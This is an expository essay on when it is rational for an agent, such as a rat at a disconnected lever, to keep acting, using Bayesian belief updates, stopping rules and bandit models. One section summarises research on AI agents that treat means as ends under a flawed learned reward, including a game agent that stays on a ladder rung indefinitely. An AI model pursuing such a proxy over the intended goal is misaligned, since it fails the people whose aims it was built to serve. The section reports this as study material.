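# When it is rational for an agent to keep acting after its actions stop working

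## Actions that stop working and agents that cannot see the change

In the study of learning and decision-making, persistence means continuing an action after it has stopped producing the outcome it used to produce. For example, a rat presses a lever for weeks, and about half of its presses, at random, bring a food pellet. After the experimenter disconnects the feeder, no press brings food, but the rat may keep pressing for quite a while before it quits.

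Psychologists can explain a rat's continued pressing of a lever that no longer delivers food as a habit that has little to do with food, but a sensible agent would also persist for a while. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether rat, person or program. The rat cannot see the feeder, so it can judge only from a run of presses without food, and it has met many such runs before. If a working lever delivers food half the time, the chance that three presses in a row all fail is one in eight, and for ten presses it is about one in a thousand. A rat that wants food should change its mind at some point, which depends on how often it believes levers break and whether it believes broken ones start working again. It is hard to work out how much persistence is sensible and to distinguish it from habit.

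### What it means for an action to work

Whether an action works is a matter of comparison. What counts is how likely the outcome is when the agent acts, set against how likely it is when the agent does nothing. The difference is the action-outcome contingency, which psychologists often write as ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

The lever delivers food on half of the rat's presses and none when the rat leaves it alone, so its contingency is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* explains that contingency ranges from +1 to −1. At +1, the outcome occurs whenever the agent acts and never otherwise. At 0, acting makes no difference, and below 0, acting makes the outcome less likely.

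People tend to forget how often an outcome occurs without their action. Colds clear up without treatment, so someone who takes a herbal remedy for every cold recovers every time, and the remedy can seem effective even if it does nothing.

The contingency between an action and an outcome can disappear in two ways. The action may stop producing the outcome, as when the experimenter disconnects the feeder. This is a broken link. Or the outcome may start to arrive whether or not the agent acts. These are free outcomes, and adding them is contingency degradation.

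Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, put the same people through both. Their 54 participants, half of them patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), watched a white triangle on a screen and could press the space bar or leave it alone. The program divided time into one-second bins. In each bin it paid out 25 pence with one probability if the participant had pressed and with another if not. The first three blocks, two minutes each, went like this:

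| Block | Chance of reward after a press | Chance of reward without a press | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working link | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2. Free outcomes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3. Broken link | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pressing was equally useless in blocks 2 and 3, but someone who pressed in every bin would have seen a change only in block 3. They would have received the same rewards in block 2 as in block 1, and then the money would have stopped in block 3.

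Usage of the term "contingency degradation" varies. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* (De Houwer, 2019) applies it to food that no longer follows a lever press, which is a broken link. Contingency degradation and a broken link leave such different evidence that separate names are useful.

### Habit, and how researchers test for it

Psychologists commonly divide learned actions into goal-directed actions and habits. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes goal-directed actions as those that subjects take because they think the actions lead to something they want at that moment.

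A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the agent has performed it there many times before, regardless of what outcome the agent expects or how much it now values that outcome. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, writes that habits depend on what precedes them rather than on their consequences, and that they form slowly, take little effort and are difficult to withhold once triggered. Habits are still useful because they handle routine problems and leave attention free for other things.

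Researchers cannot tell from a single lever press which kind of control produced it, so they change one of the two things that goal-directed action depends on and see whether the pressing changes.

Outcome devaluation reduces how much an animal wants the outcome of its action. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. On one test day they first gave each mouse 45 minutes of unlimited access to the flavour it had been earning, and on another day the same access to the other flavour. Each mouse then had ten minutes with the lever, but pressing delivered no drink. If it had, the mouse could have learned during the test that pressing now brought something it had had enough of, and the experimenters wanted to know whether it could infer this from what it already knew. A mouse that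 presses for the drink should press less when it is full of that flavour. Mice with two days on the final reward schedule did press less, but mice with seven days on it showed no reliable difference between the two test days.

The contingency test changes whether the action causes the outcome, which is what the agent's belief is about. As Balleine explains, the experimenter raises the probability of the outcome without the action until it equals the probability with it. The action then has no causal relation to the outcome, and an actor who is sensitive to this should stop. Manusky and colleagues went further and made the contingency negative. The drink came by itself every 20 seconds, but each press reset the clock, so pressing only delayed the drink.

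In both tests, an animal that adjusts counts as goal-directed, and one that carries on counts as acting from habit. Habit is therefore diagnosed by elimination, and the diagnosis depends on how a failed test is interpreted. *Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) points out that these tests confirm goal-directed control, but the field has not established a comparable criterion for confirming habit.

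### "It kept acting, so it was not acting for the outcome"

The usual reading of a failed contingency test is that the agent was not acting for the outcome, because it kept acting after the action stopped producing that outcome.

Researchers commonly treat continued responding after an action stops working as a sign of habit. Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Bad habits–good goals?*, a review of research on habit and alcohol, explain that if food suddenly arrives independently of the lever, continued responding "would be interpreted as habitual". Vaghi and colleagues describe the same assumption as part of learning theory. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* reports the convention in its plainest form, which classifies animals that stop quickly as goal-directed and those that persist as habitual.

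The conclusion does not follow from the premises. The experimenter changed the contingency, but goal-directed action depends on what the agent *believes* about the contingency. The argument therefore needs another premise, usually left unstated, that the agent knew the contingency had changed. With that premise, the argument is pretty good, because an agent that knows the lever no longer works, expects it to stay that way, and still spends effort pressing it is hard to describe as working for food. But we would also expect a hungry agent to keep pressing if it had not yet discovered the change.

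The words about effort matter as well, because if pressing takes no effort and carries no penalty, a participant who knows that it makes no difference still loses nothing by pressing. Vaghi and colleagues did not charge their participants for pressing, following the usual practice in rodent experiments of not punishing responses.

Devaluation tests rest on a similar premise, that the agent has stopped wanting the outcome. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tested this premise in *The evaluation of devaluation*. In earlier experiments, researchers had fed people a snack until they were sated and then counted continued responding for that snack as habit. But participants knew they would not have to eat their winnings immediately, and some may have wanted the food for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of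 their participants then responded in a goal-directed way, and habit-like responding was more frequent among those for whom the devaluation had worked less well. They found the same relationship when they reanalysed the data from two of the snack experiments. The reanalysis was not part of their registered plan, and a correlation leaves room for other explanations. Still, it looks as though researchers had attributed some people's responding to habit when those people still wanted the snack.

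Other critics raise broader objections to these tests. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) warn in *Hierarchical Action Control* that an actor may fail them because it is confused or forgetful, while a faulty goal-directed system still controls its behaviour. De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) argue in *Kicking the habit* that the tests are valid only if they are sensitive enough and target the outcomes that might control the behaviour.

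Those complaints are mostly about weak tests and confused subjects. The missing premise about knowledge is a problem even when the test is strong and the subject thinks clearly. An agent with perfect memory and faultless reasoning can fail to know that the link between an action and its outcome has broken, because the evidence so far is inconclusive.

Vaghi and colleagues asked participants at the end of every block to rate how far pressing caused the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100. The patients' ratings followed the true contingency much as the healthy participants' did, but the patients pressed more when the contingency was weak, so a mistaken belief is a poor explanation of the extra pressing. Asking participants what they believe is better than assuming it, but a rating given after two minutes does not show what the person believed thirty seconds in, and the method cannot be used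 with rats.

### Choosing without seeing the state

To work out what an agent should do when it does not yet know that its actions have stopped working, decision theorists start with a model consisting of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another, and a reward. If the agent can see the current state, this model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

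A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, takes away the view of the state. The agent receives only observations, which are clues whose probabilities depend on the hidden state and on what the agent just did. The lever fits this description with very little machinery:

- The hidden state is either *working* or *broken*.
- The agent can press or wait.
- It observes food or nothing. A press on a working lever yields food with probability 0.5, and in every other case nothing comes.
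- At each step a working lever breaks with some small probability *h*, the hazard rate. In the simplest version a broken lever stays broken.
- Food is worth something and a press costs a little effort.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it has to act on its belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the hidden states given everything it has done and observed. Here the belief state is a single number, *b*, the probability that the lever is working now. A pellet proves that the lever was working at that press. A blank lowers *b*, but not to zero, because working levers produce blanks too. If the agent's model of the lever is right, it can forget the history of presses and pellets, keep only *b*, and choose just as well.

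When the experimenter disconnects the feeder, the true contingency drops from 0.5 to 0. The contingency that the agent should expect is 0.5 × *b*, and *b* falls only as unrewarded presses accumulate. An agent with *b* at 0.8 should still expect a contingency of 0.4, even though the true contingency is 0. Interpreting its next press as habit therefore requires the missing premise that *b* fell to zero as soon as the feeder was disconnected.

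An agent is Bayes-optimal if it chooses so as to maximise expected reward, given a stated prior and all the evidence so far. The prior is what it believed before the evidence came in, including its beliefs about how levers behave. In symbols, the agent picks the action that maximises

E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … given *b* ]

where E stands for the expected value, r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on up to some horizon. Later steps belong in the sum because a press can buy information as well as food: whatever happens on this press will guide the ones after it. Turning the formula into an actual number of presses takes a calculation with particular costs and hazard rates.

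A choice is Bayes-optimal if it is the best one in expectation given the agent's prior and evidence, however it turns out. A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore press a dead lever many times. Two such agents can see the same run of failed presses and quit at very different points because one believes that levers hardly ever break. But with a strange enough prior, almost any amount of persistence is optimal. Bayes-optimality is therefore a good defence of persistence only if there is independent reason to think that the agent has that prior, or that the prior fits the world it has lived in.

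### When a means looks like an end

Inferring motive from persistence also matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An AI agent that keeps performing a step after it no longer serves its purpose may seem to have come to treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows in a small example how bad the results can be when an agent actually does this.

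The agent in their example spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, which it can leave only with a small probability ε at each step. It then passes through an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1, reaches a terminal goal with a large reward M, and returns to the common state. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this loop gives an average reward of about 0.97 per step. If the agent's reward function wrongly assigns 5 to the instrumental state, the agent calculates that staying there gives 5 per step and the loop only about 1.03, so it stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step forever, which is the worst result any policy can produce.

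Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their three-state example, even a slight mixing of means into ends has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They expect the problem to occur more widely but leave the general proof to later work. They do point to a video-game agent, trained on a learned reward function, that climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there indefinitely, even though climbing the ladder was only a step towards completing the level.

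Their result concerns learned reward functions, which can absorb a human's means along with the human's ends because people's choices reflect both. Nothing in the three-state example is hidden from the agent, whereas the rat at the dead lever doesn't know that the feeder is dead. The two might look alike to an observer who saw only their behaviour. The rat still wants what it always wanted, and if it was pressing for food, it would stop once it understood that the feeder was dead. Such information would not bring the other agent down from its ladder, because its reward function rewards being on the rung itself.

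## How long to keep trying: the belief update and the stopping rule

The number of failed presses a rat should accept before giving up on a lever depends on the probability *p* that a press on a working lever delivers a pellet, the effort *c* of a press, and the hazard rate *h*, which is the probability that a working lever breaks before any given press. A pellet has value 1, and effort is measured on the same scale. We assume for now that a broken lever stays broken.

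With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, a press on a working lever gains 0.4 on average, and a press on a broken one loses 0.1. If *h* is 0.01, an agent that weighs only the next press should stop after 8 failures in a row. An agent that also weighs later presses should stop after 14. Both numbers follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### From failed presses to a belief

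Suppose 10,000 rats have each just received a pellet, so each knows its lever was working at that press. Before the next press, 100 of the levers break. All the rats press again, and half of the 9,900 working levers deliver food. That leaves 5,050 rats with nothing, of which 4,950 have a working lever and 100 have a broken one. These rats cannot tell which kind of lever they have, so each should put the chance that its lever works at 4,950 in 5,050, or about 98%.

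In symbols, let *b* be the probability that the lever was working at the last press. The agent updates it in two steps. It first allows for a break since then, which gives the chance *x* that the lever will work at the next press:

x = (1 − h) × b

Then it presses and looks. If food comes, *b* becomes 1. If nothing comes,

new b = x(1 − p) / (1 − xp)

The numerator is the chance that the lever works but a press gives no reward. The denominator is the total chance that a press gives no reward, whether or not the lever works.

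Because a pellet sets *b* to 1, nothing that happened before the last pellet matters, and the agent needs to know only *n*, the number of failures since then. A lever that still works after *n* failures must have escaped breaking *n* times and failed to pay *n* times. Write *q* for the probability of doing both once:

q = (1 − h)(1 − p)

The probability of doing both *n* times is qⁿ. The other possibility is that the lever broke somewhere along the way. It may have broken before the first of these presses (probability *h*), or have survived one failure and then broken (*qh*), or have survived two (*q*²*h*), and so on. Once it has broken, every press fails for certain, so no further factors come in. The sum is h(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q), and the odds that the lever still works are one probability divided by the other:

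odds = qⁿ(1 − q) / (h(1 − qⁿ))

With *h* = 0.01, the probability that the lever still works falls to 98%, 94%, 87%, 76%, 61%, 43%, 27%, and 15% over the first eight failures. Only at the sixth failure does it become more likely that the lever is broken than that it still works.

Trained mice seem to restart their count of failures after each reward. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020) gave 18 mice two ports to poke for water, only one of which was active at a time. Each poke at the active port delivered water with probability 0.9 and made the other port active instead with probability 0.3. A mouse that added up rewards and failures would tolerate more failures at a port that had just rewarded it ten times than at one that had rewarded it once, and the mice did this in the first days of training. By days 10 to 12, the number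 of earlier rewards made no difference to how many failures they tolerated. The number of failures since the last reward was also a much better predictor of when a mouse would leave than the time it had spent at the port.

An animal can do all this without algebra. In 1980, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston applied statistical decision theory to animal behaviour, and one of the cases they modelled closely resembles the lever. An animal searches a patch that holds one item of food or none, and the longer it finds nothing, the likelier it is that the patch is empty. *Bayes' theorem and its applications in animal behaviour* (McNamara, Green and Olsson, 2006) describes that model and warns against reading too much into such behaviour. In its hypothetical example, a squirrel cracks nuts, three quarters of which take one minute on average and the rest five. A fresh nut takes two minutes on average,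 but one that has resisted for five minutes will take, by the paper's formula, about 4.8 more on average. The squirrel can do as well as possible by learning how the expected wait grows, without ever finding out that there are two kinds of nut. Similarly, a rat could behave optimally at the lever with only a counter that resets at each pellet and a number at which to quit.

### Weighing only the next press

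What should the number be? An agent that cares only about the next press should make it if the expected food exceeds the cost:

p × x > c

With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the agent keeps pressing as long as the lever has more than a 20% chance of working. At *h* = 0.01, that chance is 26.8% after seven failures and 15.3% after eight, so the agent stops after eight. It stops after four failures at *h* = 0.1 and after eleven at *h* = 0.001.

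The hazard rate *h* has only a weak effect on how long the agent persists. An agent that believes levers break a hundred times less often persists less than three times as long. A working lever fails half the time, so the evidence that a lever is broken grows exponentially with the number of consecutive failures, and a tenfold drop in *h* makes the agent tolerate only about 3.3 more failures.

### Paying for information

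The short-sighted rule is exactly right when the agent has one press left. With two presses left it is already too hasty. Take *h* = 0.01 again. The agent could press and then press a second time only if the first press brings food. If food comes, the lever has a 99% chance of working at the second press, which is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.395. The plan as a whole is worth

0.5x × (1 + 0.395) − 0.1 = 0.6975x − 0.1

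This is positive whenever *x* is above 14.3%. So between 14.3% and 20%, the agent should make a first press that loses on average, because if it gets a pellet, it learns that the next press is a good bet. If *x* is above 33.6%, it does better by pressing twice whether or not the first press produces a pellet, which is worth 0.995*x* − 0.2.

The value of the best plan is therefore zero until *x* reaches 14.3%, then rises in a straight line, and from 33.6% rises in a steeper one. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that in any problem with finitely many hidden states and finitely many decisions left, the best achievable payoff is likewise a convex function of the state probabilities, made of straight pieces. They also showed how to use this fact to calculate the best policy, and illustrated it with the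 maintenance of a machine whose internal condition the operator cannot see. The result matters because a belief can take any value between 0 and 1, and there are too many values to work through one at a time.

Now remove the limit on the number of presses, and let the agent value a pellet next year as much as a pellet now. Since failures only ever lower the belief, the best plan must be to stop after some number *N* of failures in a row. Call *V* the agent's expected net earnings from the moment after a pellet. A pellet arrives on the *k*th press if the lever survives *k* − 1 failures and then stays intact and pays, so the chance of another pellet before the agent quits is

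S = p(1 − h)(1 − q^N) / (1 − q)

The expected number of presses before that pellet, or before quitting, is the sum of the chances that the agent gets as far as each press:

T = the sum, for k from 0 to N − 1, of q^k + h(1 − q^k)/(1 − q)

Each new pellet brings 1 and puts the agent back where it started, so *V* = *S*(1 + *V*) − *cT*, and

V = (S − cT) / (1 − S)

At *h* = 0.01, quitting after *N* = 14 failures is best and earns 38.20. Quitting after 13 earns 38.19 and after 15 earns 38.15, so being off by one makes almost no difference. The short-sighted agent quits after 8 and earns 32.9.

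| Hazard rate | Short-sighted agent stops after | Chance the lever still works | Forward-looking agent stops after | Chance the lever still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 failures | 19% | 6 failures | 4.4% |
| 0.01 | 8 failures | 15% | 14 failures | 0.27% |
| 0.001 | 11 failures | 19% | 20 failures | 0.047% |

An equivalent way to state the forward-looking rule is to press as long as

p × x × (1 + V) > c

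This rule differs from the short-sighted one only in the term *V*, which can be large. At *h* = 0.001 it is about 398. After 19 failures in a row at that hazard rate, the next press has about one chance in 2,100 of bringing food, so the pellet alone is worth less than 0.0005 on average, far below the press's cost of 0.1. But a pellet would also show that the lever still works, which is worth another 398. Including that value makes the press worth about 0.19 in expectation, nearly twice its cost. After one more failure the figure falls to 0.093, which is less than the cost, so the agent should quit.

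The gap between the two agents comes entirely from the value of information. The extra presses are worth making only because the agent will see the results and act on them. If it could not tell whether food had arrived, pressing would not help it choose better later. Levers only get worse with time in this model, so a press that loses on average now would lose more later. The agent would therefore have no reason to go past the short-sighted threshold.

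The short-sighted agent sometimes abandons a lever that still works. If its model is right, it makes this mistake exactly as often as its belief implies, so at *h* = 0.001, 19% of short-sighted agents quit while the lever still works. Their expected earnings are 321 instead of 398. In this case, the people who stopped at eleven failed presses made the mistake, even though someone on their fifteenth may look as if they have stopped thinking.

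### Giving up on a risky option

Economists have a well-known version of this problem that differs from the lever example. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies players who divide their effort between a safe option and a risky one. A "bandit" here is a choice between options with uncertain payoffs, named after the slot machine. The safe option pays a steady *s*. The risky option is either good, in which case it pays lump sums at random times worth *g* per unit of time on average, or bad, in which case it never pays. The paper's examples include drug trials and oil exploration.

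A player who gets nothing from the risky option becomes steadily more pessimistic, just as the rat does. One who looks only at immediate payoffs should leave when the chance that the option is good falls to *s*/*g*. Keller and colleagues show that a lone player who looks ahead should leave at a lower belief,

μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

where μ is the player's discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option pays out. A low μ means a patient player. If *s* is a fifth of *g*, the short-sighted player leaves at 20%, as at the lever. The forward-looking player leaves at 11% when μ is 1 and at 2.2% when μ is 0.1. As the player becomes perfectly patient, the cut-off goes to zero.

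The lever agent is also perfectly patient, but at *h* = 0.01 it stops once the chance that the next press finds a working lever falls below about 0.5%. In the economists' model, the quality of the risky option never changes, so the first payout shows that the option is good and the player can keep using it forever. A working lever will eventually break, so the value of finding it intact is finite. The hazard rate therefore limits persistence much as impatience does for the economists' players.

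In both models, an agent that quits never comes back, and sometimes it quits a good option. Keller and colleagues list this among the familiar properties of the optimal strategy, and note that such mistakes become rarer as players become more patient and as the safe payoff falls. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* gives an example. A fox digs at burrows that may hold a rabbit (worth 1) or a badger (worth −1). A quarter of the burrows hold badgers in a good environment and three quarters do in a bad one, and the two environments are equally likely at the start. The fox meets a badger on its first dig. The odds are now three to one that the environment is bad, and another dig would lose 0.25 on average, but the optimal fox digs again because it might learn something useful. It finds a rabbit, then two more badgers. The chance of a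 bad environment is now 90%, and the fox gives up. It learns nothing more about the burrows after that, so it can't discover its mistake if the environment was good.

### Levers that never fail or never break

If *p* = 1, a working lever always gives a reward. Then *q* = 0, so the odds that the lever still works drop to zero after a single failure, and the agent should quit at once, whatever it believes about how often levers break. In this model, persistence is rational only because working levers sometimes fail to give a reward, so training with occasional rewards might produce more of it.

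If *h* = 0, levers never break. The odds in the formula are then infinite after any number of failures, so an agent that has received even one pellet should attribute any losing streak to bad luck and never stop, provided that *p* exceeds *c*. An agent that has never received a pellet may doubt that the lever ever worked. If it considers only the next press, or values later pellets less than earlier ones as the economists' players do, it should eventually give up even if *h* = 0. A perfectly patient agent should still keep going, because a first pellet would reveal a lever that will produce pellets forever.

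### Why an agent that has stopped should try again

So far a broken lever has stayed broken. Suppose instead that at each step someone repairs it with probability *r*. While the agent rests, it sees nothing, but its belief moves anyway:

next x = (1 − h)x + r(1 − x)

If *x* is low, there is little left to break and a lot to repair, so *x* rises. It approaches r/(r + h), which is the share of time that the lever works in the long run. After *k* steps of rest,

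x after k steps = r/(r + h) + (1 − h − r)^k × (x at the start − r/(r + h))

A run of failures is strong evidence that the lever was broken when the agent pressed it, but weaker evidence that it is still broken fifty steps later.

If *h* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.005, the lever works a third of the time in the long run. The short-sighted agent still quits after 8 failures, when the chance that the next press finds a working lever has fallen to 16%. It then rests for 16 steps, until the chance is back above 20%, and presses once. If that press fails, the chance drops to 11%, and the agent rests for 33 steps before pressing once more. It repeats this 33-step rest and single press until a pellet comes.

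Liu and Zhao (2008), in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index*, derive the same recovery of belief for a radio user choosing between channels that switch between good and bad. ("Restless" means that the options change even while nobody uses them.) They prove that with a single channel and a fixed reward for leaving it alone, the best policy is to try the channel only when the belief that it is good exceeds a threshold, and they give the waiting time before the next try. If the threshold is at or above the long-run share of time the channel is good, a user whose belief is at or below the threshold should never return. The user's problem is easier than the rat's, because one try reveals the state of the channel. *On the Whittle Index for Restless Multi-armed Hidden Markov Bandits* (2016) treats the noisier case, in which each try gives only a signal of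 the state and the user has to maintain a belief.

For the short-sighted agent at the lever, trying again makes sense only if *r*/(*r* + *h*) exceeds 20%, so repairs must be more than a quarter as frequent as breaks. For the forward-looking agent at *h* = 0.01, a press is worthwhile whenever the lever has more than a 0.5% chance of working. Even if only one broken lever in 10,000 gets repaired per step, that chance eventually rises to about 1%, so another press is better than never pressing again.

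Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions*, calculated the optimal policy for a more complex world of this kind. Trying succeeds with probability 0.8 in good conditions and 0.2 in bad ones. A success adds 1 to the payoff and a failure subtracts 1. Conditions switch at a rate of either 0.4 or 0.01 per step. The optimal agent sometimes tries even when failure is more likely than success, because it might learn from the result. After failures, it alternates between resting and trying, and the rests lengthen as failures accumulate until they level off at 13 steps.

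The rests lengthen because the agent is also learning how often conditions switch. A long losing streak suggests that conditions change slowly, so there is less point in checking soon. After 20 successes, only a few failures are enough to make the agent rest for a long time, because it has concluded that conditions rarely change and are now bad. Belief in stability prolongs persistence at the lever, but here bad conditions end at the same low rate as good ones. Trimmer and colleagues say that the result depends on this symmetry, and that with unequal rates a long run of success might make the agent slower to give up.

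Their agents also make the fox's mistake, but not permanently. When conditions are good and switch slowly, almost one in ten agents is resting at any given time. An observer who knew the true conditions would think the resting agents apathetic.

### When the agent should stop sooner or later

The counts of 8 and 14 at *h* = 0.01 assume that the agent knows what pressing costs, has the right beliefs about levers, has nothing better to do, and gets no hint of the break except the missing food. Here is what happens to the counts when these assumptions change, with no repairs and everything else as before:

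| Change | Short-sighted agent stops after | Forward-looking agent stops after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 14 |
| Pressing costs 0.2 | 7 | 12 |
| Pressing costs 0.01 | 12 | 17 |
| Doing something else earns 0.1 per step | 7 | 12 |
| Agent believes that *h* is 0.1 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent believes that *h* is 0.001 | 11 | 20 |
| A warning lamp is dark at every failure | 3 | 4 |

Reducing the effort of each press to a tenth adds only three or four to the number of failures the agent should accept before stopping, but if pressing takes no effort, the agent has no reason to stop at all. If the agent is unsure how much effort pressing takes and cannot learn more about it, it should use its best estimate, so an agent that overestimates the effort will quit early. An observer who thinks pressing is tiring for a rat that barely notices it will wrongly conclude that the rat persists too long.

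A wrong prior does more damage, and quitting too soon is worse than waiting too long, at least when the agent has nothing better to do. If levers really break at a rate of 0.1, but the agent believes 0.001 and holds out for 20 failures instead of 6, its expected earnings after a pellet fall from 2.9 to 1.7. If levers really break at 0.001, but the agent believes 0.1 and quits after 6 failures instead of 20, its expected earnings fall from 398 to 45. A working lever has about a 1 in 64 chance of failing on any given six presses in a row, so an agent that quits after 6 failures will soon abandon a lever that would have kept feeding it for about another thousand presses.

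McNamara and colleagues suggest that an animal could get the right prior from two sources, its own past and the environment in which its ancestors evolved. They also point out that no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. A rat whose history has led it to assign zero probability to a lever breaking will keep pressing after any number of failures, which is rational given its prior. A good rule can perform badly in a laboratory, where the experimenter does something with no precedent in the animal's world.

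An alternative that yields 0.1 per step has exactly the same effect as subtracting 0.1 from the net reward of each press, because each press means giving that up. This is the familiar result in foraging theory that an animal should leave a patch sooner when the other patches are richer. But if the alternative takes time or effort to reach, the agent should keep trying longer. When Vertechi and colleagues put a barrier between the two ports, the mice's average travel time rose from 1.9 to 2.7 seconds, and they tolerated 0.42 more failures on average before leaving. People playing a video-game version of the task tolerated 0.59 more when the journey took longer. Both species also adjusted to how often a working site gave a reward.

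Signals of the break have the largest effect in the table. The lamp is lit on 90% of presses when the lever works and on 10% when it is broken, whether or not food comes. A failure with the lamp dark is therefore far stronger evidence of a break than a failure alone, and three or four of them are enough for the agent to stop. A lit lamp would keep the agent pressing. Signals can also come from something other than the lever. Castro and Gamiz (2026) analyse the maintenance of a machine with one fully monitored component and one that the operator can observe only partially. The health of the monitored component affects how the other one wears, so monitoring the first can tell the operator something about the second. The pellet is also a signal that the lever works, but it is a perfect one only because food never arrives unless the rat presses.

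Even so, a forward-looking agent loses little by having to infer the break from failures. If a bell rang the moment the lever broke, the agent at *h* = 0.01 could expect to earn 39.6 after a pellet, compared with 38.2 without the bell. Most of that difference comes from the presses that the agent without a bell makes on a dead lever before it gives up.

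## Belief in stability and the problem of telling bad luck from change

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, show why the cause of a bad result matters with the example of a driver whose trip to work takes much longer than usual. If a lorry has broken down, the driver should take the same road tomorrow, but if road works have started, the driver should try another. The driver can't tell from the queue alone whether the cause is temporary or lasting.

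A rat has the same problem whenever a press brings no food. The stopping rule determines how many failures the rat should accept, but only if the rat already has estimates of *p*, the chance that a press on a working lever brings food, and *h*, the chance that the lever breaks. To learn them from its own presses, the rat has to tell bad luck from change.

### Noise, change and the speed of learning

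Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, separate two sources of unpredictability. Stochasticity is the scatter of single outcomes around their true average. Volatility is how much the true average itself moves from one trial to the next. Their starting point is the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. After each outcome, the learner shifts its estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen. The fraction it shifts by is the learning rate:

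α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here *w* is the learner's uncertainty about the average, *v* is the volatility and *s* is the stochasticity. If *w* = 1, *v* = 1 and *s* = 2, the learner moves its estimate halfway to each new outcome. If *v* rises to 4, it moves the estimate 71% of the way, because its old evidence goes out of date quickly. If *v* stays at 1 and *s* rises to 8, it moves the estimate only 20% of the way, because any single outcome is weak evidence about the average.

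Volatility and stochasticity are hard to tell apart because both make outcomes more variable. One lever might deliver a pellet at random on half of all presses, while another delivers one on every press for twenty presses, then none for twenty, and so on. Both deliver pellets half the time, and only the order of the outcomes distinguishes them. On the alternating lever, each result is usually the same as the last one. Piray and Daw's learner relies on the correlation between successive outcomes, which volatility raises and stochasticity lowers. After a run of pellets, a single failure is reason enough to stop pressing the alternating lever, but it is hardly evidence of anything on the random one.

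A learner that can represent only noise or only change will mistake one for the other. In Piray and Daw's simulations, a learner with no notion of noise took it for change and learned faster as the noise increased, when it should have learned more slowly. They suggest that something similar happens in anxiety, and cite a study of 122 people in which anxious participants were more likely to switch after a single loss. Rats with damage to part of the amygdala seem to make the opposite mistake. A change in what a light predicted made healthy rats learn faster afterwards but made the damaged rats learn more slowly, as if they had taken the change for noise. Both accounts reinterpret experiments that other people designed for other purposes, so they show little more than that the idea is workable.

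### Why occasional rewards prolong persistence

Partial reinforcement means rewarding only some of an animal's responses during training. In extinction, the phase when rewards stop, animals trained this way usually keep responding longer than animals that were rewarded every time. Psychologists have known about this partial reinforcement extinction effect for most of a century, and it was hard for their theories to explain. If rewards strengthen a response and failures weaken it, an animal that has already had many failures should have the weaker response and give up first.

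Courville, Daw and Touretzky (2006), in *Bayesian theories of conditioning in a changing world*, describe the same problem for a more sophisticated theory, in which surprise speeds up learning. In this theory, an animal rewarded at random can never predict the next reward exactly, so it should always be surprised and quickly learn that the rewards have stopped. They propose that the animal predicts the probability of reward. A missed reward then need not suggest a change, just as getting tails from a fair coin gives no reason to think that the coin has changed.

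Surprise speeds up learning in some experiments. Hall and Pearce taught rats that a tone meant a moderate shock, then left out the shock on a few trials, and these rats adjusted faster when the shock later became stronger. Piray and Daw's model reproduces both this result and the extinction effect. It treats sudden omissions after a long stable period as change, and omissions scattered evenly through training as noise. Earlier models that estimated only volatility predicted the opposite of the extinction effect, because they treated the scattered omissions as change too.

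In experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, pigeons pecked at a lit key that signalled food. Some birds got food on every trial, and others on as few as one in ten. Once the food stopped, the birds that had been fed less often took more trials to stop pecking. But the number of rewards the birds would have received in those trials under their old schedule was about the same for every group. A bird fed on one trial in ten took about ten times as many unrewarded trials to stop as a bird fed on every trial.

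Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, derives this regularity by treating extinction as a problem of detecting change. The animal compares two descriptions of its history. In the first, the probability of reward has stayed the same, so one number is enough. In the second, the probability changed at some point, which takes three numbers to describe: the probability before, the probability after, and the time of the change. The three-number description can always be made to fit at least as well, even when nothing has changed, because random sequences contain lucky and unlucky stretches. Bayesian comparison corrects for this by spreading that description's prior probability over all the changes that might have happened. Each possible change gets a smaller share, so the comparison favors the three-number description only if the evidence for a change is strong.

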